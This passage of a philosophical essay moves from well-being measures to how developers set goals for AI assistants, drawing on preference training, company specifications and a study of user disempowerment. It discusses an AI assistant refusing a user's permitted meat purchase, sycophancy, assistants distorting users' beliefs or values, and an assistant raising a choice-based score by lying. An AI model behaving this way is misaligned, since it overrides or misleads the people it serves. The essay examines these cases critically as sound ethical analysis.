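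Perfectionists do not have to define a single best life for everybody. A government that followed Raz would keep careers in both law and music available without steering anyone towards either. A government that was neutral about philosophical theories could still set one target for the whole population by averaging what people said they wanted.

### Measures designed with the people they describe

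Statistics on well-being also depend on value judgements. As Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) point out, scientists cannot define a term like "well-being" without an evaluative standard, often a controversial one. They therefore think researchers should design such measures with the people concerned. In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues contrast this approach with that of a "social planner", who leaves the choice of standard to supposedly dispassionate experts.

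*Development of the What Matters 2 Adults (WM2A) wellbeing measure* (Howard, Garvey and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes an Australian project to create a questionnaire based on what matters to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. Earlier researchers had mostly reworded or translated questionnaires based on Western and often biomedical ideas of health. An Aboriginal researcher and a non-Indigenous researcher jointly led the WM2A project, and an Indigenous advisory group guided it throughout.

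The researchers held "yarning circles", a form of group conversation, with 359 adults around the country. They used the participants' own words to write 50 candidate items, then asked 17 people to think aloud while answering them, to check that the wording made sense. They then ran statistical tests on data from two national surveys, with 312 and 354 respondents. The final version has 32 items in ten domains, including "Culture & Country", "Caring for others", "Feeling valued" and "Racism & worries".

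Howard and colleagues write that the statistics "guided, rather than determined" these choices. One analysis sorted the items into eight groups, but the finished measure has ten domains. The team dropped 18 items because they overlapped with others or performed badly in the tests, and kept several because of what they covered. A statistical test can show only that answers to two questions go together, not whether either question is about something that matters. Choosing the items therefore also took judgement, though a statistician might worry that this makes the measure less objective.

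The domains also bear on Hersch's question about which values are welfare values. The participants and advisers included caring for others, which someone working from a list of self-regarding goods would probably have left out or counted as a burden on the carer. They did not need a theory of well-being to include it, although people with such a theory could still argue that they were wrong.

The items alone do not show how much pride or hope would make up for how much racism. According to AIHW's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander SEWB measures*, the project aims for a "preference-based" measure, which weights the answers by First Nations adults' own preferences. Younger people may need a different measure. *National study shares wellbeing perspectives of First Nations youth* (Clark, 2026) reports on research with 172 people aged 12 to 17, for whom well-being seemed to have more to do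 with belonging than with anything on a clinical checklist.

Researchers still influence a measure when they design it with the people it concerns. Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship, defined "thriving" with three academics and a group of people who had experienced such hardship. The group distrusted life-satisfaction scores, partly because one woman said she would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband. Happiness hardly came up in the interviews either. But one of the two academics who analysed them had already published a theory of well-being that gave happiness a smaller role, and they later acknowledged that this might have affected the result.

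A few hundred participants also cannot speak for everyone the measure describes. An Aboriginal woman in Sydney may care little about her connection to Country, the land her people come from, and score low in that domain without thinking her life is worse for it. This hardly matters if a health service uses average scores to find out whether a programme is helping, but it would matter a good deal if a caseworker treated her low score as a problem to solve, because the caseworker would then be trying to give her a life that other people had described.

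## Setting goals for AI systems that serve other people

A company that trains an AI assistant decides in advance how it will treat everyone who uses it, so a mistake about what is good for people can affect many users at once, whereas a caseworker's mistake affects one person at a time. More than a billion people use such systems every month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). It is fairly clear what would help someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed, but much less clear what would help someone who asks about a marriage, an illness or a career.

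Developers must choose a goal for these systems because they train them by rewarding some answers over others. After a language model has learned to predict text, people typically compare its answers and say which they prefer. The developers train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict these ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Whoever decides what makes one answer better than another therefore chooses the assistant's goal.

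Suppose Nadia quarrels with her sister and, at midnight, asks an AI assistant to write a message telling her sister that she never wants to see her again. The assistant could write the message, tell Nadia she is right, ask how she will feel in the morning, or try to save the relationship. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several goals that might lead to such responses. A system could follow people's instructions or intentions, satisfy the preferences their behaviour reveals or those they would have if informed and rational, promote their well-being, or act on moral values.

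### Instructions, preferences and extrapolated wishes

If the assistant simply follows instructions, it writes the message and leaves Nadia to decide what is good for her. Even following instructions takes some interpretation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may want several. If Nadia is hoping for an apology, the message may defeat her purpose, just as refusing the tube might defeat Bob's. An assistant can point this out and still write the message if she wants it.

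OpenAI's Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave, gives instructions a large role. It ranks instructions from the company, from developers who build on its models and from users, and describes what to do when they conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue independently. If the company trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get one without having to justify the idea.

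But instructions do not cover everything. Nadia has not said whether she wants an opinion on the quarrel, so the assistant needs a default. OpenAI lets users override most of its defaults, but many people will never try. A developer cannot avoid influencing these users, just as a cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter.

Ratings fill such gaps with whatever people like at the time. This works well when a user can immediately see whether an answer is good, as with code that runs. It works less well for Nadia, who may give the highest rating to an answer that takes her side. Researchers call an AI's tendency to flatter and agree *sycophancy*. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences mix people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the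 same whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. Parfit's addict raised the same difficulty for the theory that what is good for a person is fulfilling her strongest desires.

An obvious remedy is to use the wishes people would have if they were thinking more clearly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred will give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to require more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to stop them from doing something they would predictably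 regret.

The proposal is meant to keep programmers from imposing their values on everyone else. But Fred's case involves only one false belief, while extrapolating a person's wishes may change so much about her that the result is no longer hers. This is the usual problem with idealised selves. Agreement is also a poor guide to how one person should live. On reflection, nearly everyone might agree that nobody should starve, but they might not agree on whether Nadia should forgive her sister.

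Edelman and colleagues make a related objection to economists who correct preferences for bias. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice, and they can't decide either from preferences alone. Nadia's anger may be distorting her judgement, or it may have made her notice how her sister has treated her for years. A developer who discounts wishes formed in anger has taken a position on this before Nadia starts using the system.

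### The dispute over training for well-being

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, think developers should aim directly at human flourishing. They compare existing work on AI safety with twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness much more than good lives. An assistant can avoid every forbidden output and still flatter its users. If developers trained it to support people's health, relationships and sense of purpose, it might be less likely to flatter them.

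They also warn that this could become paternalism if a system has hidden assumptions about the good life and pushes people towards a narrow set of values. They want individual users and communities to decide what the system should promote. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help her act in line with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals.

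Guidance that Nadia has asked for is not paternalistic under Gerald Dworkin's definition. But she may not have consented to everything the system does. If she turned on a well-being setting in January because she wanted to sleep better and drink less, she did not obviously agree to let it take her sister's side in June. Marc faced the same problem when he tried to work out what his relationship with Sarah allowed him to do about her drinking.

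Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that companies keep the ordinary assistant but also offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. They imagine someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest really likes him. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer the first time. After several weeks, the same reassurance may be keeping him from facing the truth, but a rater who sees only one answer at a time won't notice.

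Nobody knows for weeks whether a conversation did any good, so Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with features of single answers that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A more demanding method is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by their later results, including how much the user regrets what she did.

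Regret is an attractive measure because it comes from the user herself. But an assistant can reduce her regret either by helping her choose well or by persuading her afterwards that she did. If developers reward only low regret, they will also reward the persuasion, which is the problem of the benefactor who produces the endorsement himself. Anderson and colleagues also mention an established life-satisfaction questionnaire, but a user's score could rise because the assistant had helped her find a better job or because it had taught her to expect less. Anderson and colleagues say they are not committed to any one philosophy of well-being, but a developer who trains a system to raise particular scores has to treat those scores as the goal.

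Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism with user choice, reversibility and transparency. A user could ask for a concierge that does what she says, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the system disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, citing her stated goals or evidence, and she could overrule it or leave the mode. They admit that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen design still steer people. A button marked "well-being" encourages users to think that it leads to what is good for them, whichever questionnaire the developer used.

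These safeguards make the proposal much less objectionable, but they also limit what it can do. Nadia can switch off the coach at midnight, when she may need it most. Delaying the change by a day would make the mode more effective but less reversible. Perhaps she could choose the delay in advance, like gamblers who lock themselves out of their accounts. Anderson and colleagues' models of good help include therapists, mentors and parents who refuse to give their children sweets on demand. The therapist is a better comparison than the parent for a system that claims to avoid paternalism, because an adult can find another therapist.

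Edelman and colleagues want to help people pursue their own vision of a good life, which requires telling durable values from passing wants. They propose *thick models of value*, which would record why someone values something and how it fits with her other values. A ranking of options can't record that someone values her health in order to be there for her children. With a thick model, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life, though Edelman and colleagues describe such models as still mostly theoretical.

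A value's durability does not show that it should guide someone's life. In Plant's example, a gay man cannot stop believing that his actions are wrong. Edelman and colleagues can reply that they care whether someone would endorse a value on reflection. But they also want to separate tastes, fads and addictions from "things most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love and responsibility. That standard could exclude the man who counts blades of grass, however long he has reflected. They say that they constrain only what can count as a value, as grammar constrains language, but the man will feel that they have also rejected his judgment about how to live.

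### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith list five things for Claude to consider when helping someone: the person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. Under autonomy they include "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview", which is close to Feinberg's personal sovereignty. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may say so but should try to fix it the user's way. Under well-being, they ask Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

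Anthropic's guidelines for Claude combine several of the candidate goals. They allow a user to rely on Claude in ways she "would endorse on reflection", which is an appeal to an idealised self. They also appeal to "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life, and count flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive. This is more like an objective list, though a subjectivist could accept it as a summary of what most people want from their friends. The guidelines leave the model to judge how much weight each consideration should get. Good doctors also work without a formula. But patients whose doctor worries too much about their long-term good can go to a colleague who worries less, whereas a model with the same fault will have it in millions of conversations.

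OpenAI writes more about following instructions and less about flourishing, but it cannot avoid the subject. When it published an earlier version of its Model Spec, it wrote that its models should help users "make their own best decisions", partly by understanding their goals and giving critical feedback. It has also committed to optimising responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep this commitment, it has to know when time spent with its chatbot benefits a user. It could ask users, but people don't always notice when they are spending too long on something they enjoy.

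### How often users hand over their judgement

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended. In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that real conversations with Claude undermine people's judgement, analysing 1.5 million from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions conflict with her values.

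They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, against her real values. Or she might submit a public comment that the assistant wrote at her request but that does not express her opinion.

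A conversation seldom reveals a person's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and had an AI model rate the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Systematically relying on the assistant for moral judgements, for instance, counted as severe. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user saying that she regretted sending a message the assistant had written.

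| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Severe potential was rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

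In its summary of the study, Anthropic emphasises that users asked Claude what to do, asked it for messages to send, and usually accepted its answers with little resistance. Some had Claude write dozens of romantic messages, with advice about how many hours to wait before replying.

To find out how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted or made judgements against their own values, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. This may be because someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed it.

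Training on these ratings might encourage the behaviour. To test this, the researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring the behaviour out, then used an ordinary preference model to choose among them. The rate of disempowering answers barely changed, so the preference model did not favour them as users seemed to, but it did not correct the problem either.

The figures are rough. They come from one company's product and from single conversations, so they miss most of what users did afterwards. The researchers found that more than 95 per cent of the AI ratings were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less obliging answer. Potential disempowerment became more common in the rated sample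 between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may have been because of changes in the models, in how people use them, or in who leaves ratings.

It is also hard to tell whether a choice was true to someone's values. Users who regretted a message sometimes wrote "it wasn't me", which the researchers count as a sign that it was inauthentic. But many of these messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and a user whose message had won back her boyfriend might have felt it expressed her perfectly. Asking for moral guidance also doesn't show that someone has abandoned her own values, since she may value good advice. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless, and that the high ratings may reflect a lasting desire to defer. The study is therefore evidence that a quick rating is a poor guide to what people think later, but it is weaker evidence of how many people an assistant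 has led away from their values.

### The assistant that will not buy meat

An assistant can also interfere by refusing a request. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine a personal assistant that will not buy meat for its user because its rules forbid it. The rules then affect what the user eats, even though he does not accept them. They argue that this could be indirect coercion by the people who wrote the rules, not by the AI, just as someone who restricts a partner's bank account coerces the partner through the bank.

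Whether this is coercion depends on the alternatives. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, he is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. If everyone has to use this assistant to shop, he can't buy meat, or can do so only with great difficulty. Keeping several differently designed assistants available would therefore prevent the coercion, even if people still disagreed about meat. But switching may be hard after years with an assistant that has adapted to his habits and handles his bills, and a choice of five assistants doesn't help much if all five have the same rule.

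A refusal may be paternalistic without being coercive. Rob did not coerce Fatima by hiding the keys to his own car, but she could still resent it. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for a user because animals suffer, its developers are not acting paternalistically, whether or not they are right. If it refuses because of the user's cholesterol, they are treating his diet as their business. The user gets no meat either way, so he needs to know the reason for the rule to tell which complaint to make.

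Many people think that those affected by an AI system's rules should help to choose them. Gabriel argued in 2020 that, because people disagree about morality, developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, rather than for the one true moral theory. Steingrüber and Baum explain that a democratic version is appealing because a fair procedure might justify a rule that nobody can prove is correct. One of their two main doubts is that the procedure also needs justifying, since some people may reasonably reject its rules. The other is that whatever everyone can agree on may be too little to regulate an AI system, so developers would have to add rules that some users do not accept.

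Voting might also lead to better rules. The best-known argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to questions with one right and one wrong answer. If voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three people will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 per cent. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Voters who have never met Nadia are unlikely to judge independently what is good for her. If they are like the participants in Cologne who restricted strangers' choices, they will rely on their own preferences, and adding more voters will not make the result more accurate.

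A vote is a reasonable way to decide how far assistants may help people harm others, because everyone has a stake in that. It is a much weaker justification for rules that protect users from themselves. Such a vote would let a majority impose its tastes on people's private lives, as Mill feared, and would set one target for people with different ideals. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement, public participation and protection against monopoly. For decisions that mainly affect the user, protection against monopoly seems the most important.

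### Keeping people able to choose

If every definition of a user's good is open to dispute, developers might instead aim to preserve her ability to choose. One way to make this idea precise is *empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Someone who can bring about eight results has 3 bits of empowerment, and doubling the number of results adds one bit. An assistant could try to increase its user's empowerment without taking a view on which result she ought to want.

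The empowerment measure counts results without considering what they are. A choice between 32 breakfast cereals is worth 5 bits, while a choice between staying with a violent husband and leaving him is worth 1. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore put supplying the cereals ahead of helping its user find a lawyer. To prevent this, a developer must decide that some choices are more meaningful than others, which is a judgement about what matters in a life. Critics raised the same objection to Feinberg's idea of a child's open future.

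People also give up options to get what they want, for example by marrying or having children. In simulations of shared control, an autopilot that gave too much weight to keeping the pilot's options open tended to hover, which interfered with the pilot's attempts to land. If developers measure the options a person *believes* she has, an assistant could improve her score by lying to her.

Developers could let each user decide which choices matter to her, much as Haybron and Tiberius argue that governments should consult people's own values. This is a sensible starting point, but it is least useful to the people who most need help. A woman who has never considered leaving her husband, for example, will not list leaving among the choices she wants to protect. If the assistant raises the possibility, its developers are relying on their own opinion that she should have that choice.

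That opinion, like the judgement that public goals should include health, is much more limited than a definition of her best state, because she can learn where to find a lawyer and still stay married. Even a developer who claims to make no such judgements has to decide whether choices about cereal and marriage count equally. A developer who admits to making a few can defend them openly.

Preserving choice cannot be the only goal, however. Sharma and colleagues think the immediate safety of users in acute crisis should take precedence over empowering them. Soft paternalists can agree if the crisis has impaired the user's judgement, but the exception is harder to justify if it has not. An assistant that sees only a few lines of text will struggle to tell whether the user's judgement is impaired.

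A user could also lose the ability to choose while every option stays open. Suppose Nadia asks the assistant about each quarrel, follows its advice and is pleased with the results. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself, since people who use GPS have lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. They make an exception for skills a person needs in order to see her situation accurately or act on her values. Judging her own quarrels is probably one of these skills, and Mill would say it improves only with practice. But if Nadia knows this and would still rather have the advice, respect for her choices gives the developers no clear reason to withhold it.

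The assistant could write the message tonight and mention that Nadia might want to reread it in the morning. This is little trouble for her and makes it easier to avoid a rift she may be unable to repair. The developers have still assumed that a message is worth a second look when she could lose her sister over it, but not when it is about parking. She can send the message at once if she disagrees.
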